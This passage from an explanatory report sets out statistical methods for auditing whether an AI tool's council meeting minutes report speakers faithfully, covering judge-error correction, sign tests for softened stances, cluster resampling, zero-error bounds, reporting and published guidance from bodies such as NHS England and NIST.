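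In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. He measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before sharing a correction between them.

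Fiedler and Lee et al. prefer different corrections. Fiedler found that PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust them, worked better with a poor judge. Lee et al. show that methods of this family give wrong results if errors are more common in the labelled set than in the material under test. PPI++ therefore suits a labelled set drawn at random from the tool's own summaries, while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits one with extra errors added.

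### Testing for direction

Suppose 40 of the 48 statements that the council's coders found misreported or missing involve a stance shift. The tool softened 30 and hardened 10. The sign test calculates how often a split at least this lopsided would occur if each shift were equally likely to go either way, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 30 or more heads is about 0.0011, and the chance of 30 or more tails is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

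Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the imbalance. The 95% interval for the share that soften is 60% to 86%, which is more informative than the p-value. But half of the sample is difficult statements, many of them hostile, and a furious remark is easier to soften than to intensify. The imbalance may be smaller in ordinary council business.

A matched test avoids this problem, and the team can analyse it in the same way. Suppose the team tests 200 pairs of likely and unlikely statements. The tool gets both statements right in 170 pairs and both wrong in 4. In each of the other 26 pairs, it gets one statement wrong, and in 21 of them that is the unlikely statement. The sign test on those 26 pairs also gives a p-value of about 0.002. The error rates are 12.5% for unlikely statements and 4.5% for likely ones.

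The team should choose its main tests before coding starts. If it tests twenty topics and speakers separately, it can expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if the tool has no bias.

### Errors that come from the same meeting

The calculations so far treat every claim as independent, but claims from the same hearing share speakers, a room and a transcript. Suppose three of the 40 hearings had a faulty microphone, and the judge flagged nine of the ten claims from each. Another 33 hearings had one flag each and four had none, for a total of 60 flags. A different sample of 40 hearings might have included no faulty microphones, and in that case the judge would have flagged about 9% of the claims. With six faulty microphones, it would have flagged about 21%.

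To allow for this, the team can resample by meeting, a method that statisticians call a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 40 hearings at random from the 40, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the claims from the hearings drawn, and calculate the flagged share.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest give the 95% interval.

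For these hearings, the interval for the flagged share is about 9% to 23%. Treating the claims as independent would have given 12% to 19%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this method with the correction for judge error. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled 82 papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in both, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The same procedure would put the council's true error rate between roughly 0% and 24%. That range is too wide to base a decision on, and checking more claims from the same 40 hearings would hardly narrow it. A team that can check 400 claims would learn more by taking two from each of 200 hearings.

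The sign test has the same weakness. Suppose softening outnumbered hardening in 14 hearings and the reverse was true in 6. Counting each hearing once gives a p-value of 0.12 instead of 0.002, so the evidence of a directional bias is much weaker.

Mixed-effects models, which can give each meeting its own adjustment, are an alternative to resampling. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for AI benchmarks. These models can also show how much of the variation comes from the test items, but a small team will probably find resampling easier to explain to a council.

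### When no serious errors turn up

Suppose the council changes the tool's instructions, and the team then checks 150 new summaries, each from a different hearing, and finds no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 2%, because a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of producing 150 summaries without one.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a team finds no errors in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. A council that publishes 1,000 summaries a year could have as many as 20 with a serious error.

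The limit rises if the cases aren't independent. If the 150 summaries cover five agenda items from each of 30 hearings, and serious errors tend to affect a whole hearing, the team has in effect checked only 30 cases and the limit is about 10%. The limit also rises if the coders miss errors. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, a 2% limit becomes 2.5%.

### What to put in the report

Readers need to know exactly what the team tested: the model's version, the prompt, the dates, and who or what made the transcripts. The report should give the quality of the transcripts too, since some errors begin there. Then come the rates for unsupported claims and for omissions, with intervals, followed by the direction of the errors and some examples. For the council, a short version might read:

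> "We tested version 3 of the tool, with the council's own prompt, on 40 planning hearings. Software transcribed the hearings, three of which had very poor sound. About 10% of the claims in the minutes were unfaithful, but the figure could be from 0% to 24%. The minutes misreported or left out 4% of ordinary statements and 20% of unusual, hostile, conditional or incoherent ones, or an estimated 5.6% of all statements (3% to 9%). Of 40 changes of stance, 30 made the speaker sound milder, though this was not consistent enough across hearings to rule out chance. In one case, the minutes recorded that a councillor backed a scheme, when she had said she would back it only if the bus stop stayed."

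Each percentage needs a clear denominator. HTN (2026) quotes a report by Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, on its pilots of AI tools that write clinical notes. The report found that 44.4% of users had come across a hallucination in at least one encounter. This is a percentage of users, not of notes. If each user had 20 encounters and errors occurred at random, about 3% of encounters would contain an error. With 100 encounters each, the figure would be about 0.6%. The examples are more informative than the percentage. One tool added advice that the clinician hadn't given, and another added a person who wasn't in the room.

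The team should keep the transcripts, summaries and labels, as Cisco's system does, so it can repeat the audit when the supplier changes the model.

### Published guidance

No standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to set out a full audit of whether summaries report speakers faithfully. The closest is NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that listen to consultations and draft notes. It tells NHS organisations to audit clinical documentation continuously and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The risks it names include omissions and recording a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis. It doesn't say how many notes to check, how to score them or how to test whether errors lean in one direction. NHS England plans to publish further guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026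 and 2027.

The council's team could borrow two practices from the NHS guidance: including speakers with different accents, speech impairments or English as a second language in its sample, and collecting error reports from users between audits.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document recommends defining precisely what an evaluation measures, checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and keeping some periodic human review. These steps match the procedure above. But the document mostly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, so it offers little help with directional bias.

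Britain's local government ministry, MHCLG, has a new tool for drafting housing officers' case notes. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) says continuous automated checks of transcription, summary quality and bias will let the ministry "move away from periodic manual reviews". Continuous checks could catch a sudden change much sooner than a yearly audit would. Officers will also review every draft before it enters a case record. But people often approve faulty text, and *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026) warns that automatic similarity scores are limited in judging whether a summary captures votes and the reasons for decisions. A small human-coded sample, perhaps 50 meetings every few months, would show whether the automated scores still agree with human judgment.

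*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. An audit of minutes would fit within this general framework, but the team would still have to supply the sampling plan and the coding guide.

In Britain, the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* calls for a national assurance framework with standard templates for data protection, equality impact and consent. A template for auditing faithfulness would be a sensible addition, because local authorities have no detailed information on how AI transcription tools compare for accuracy or bias, according to *Scribe and prejudice?*, a Global Government Forum article on the tools' use in social work. Local Transcribe builds on a tool called Minute. The government's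 page on Minute, *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, reports that early users saved an hour on the minutes of each hour-long meeting, but lists the full quality assurance of that analysis as forthcoming.
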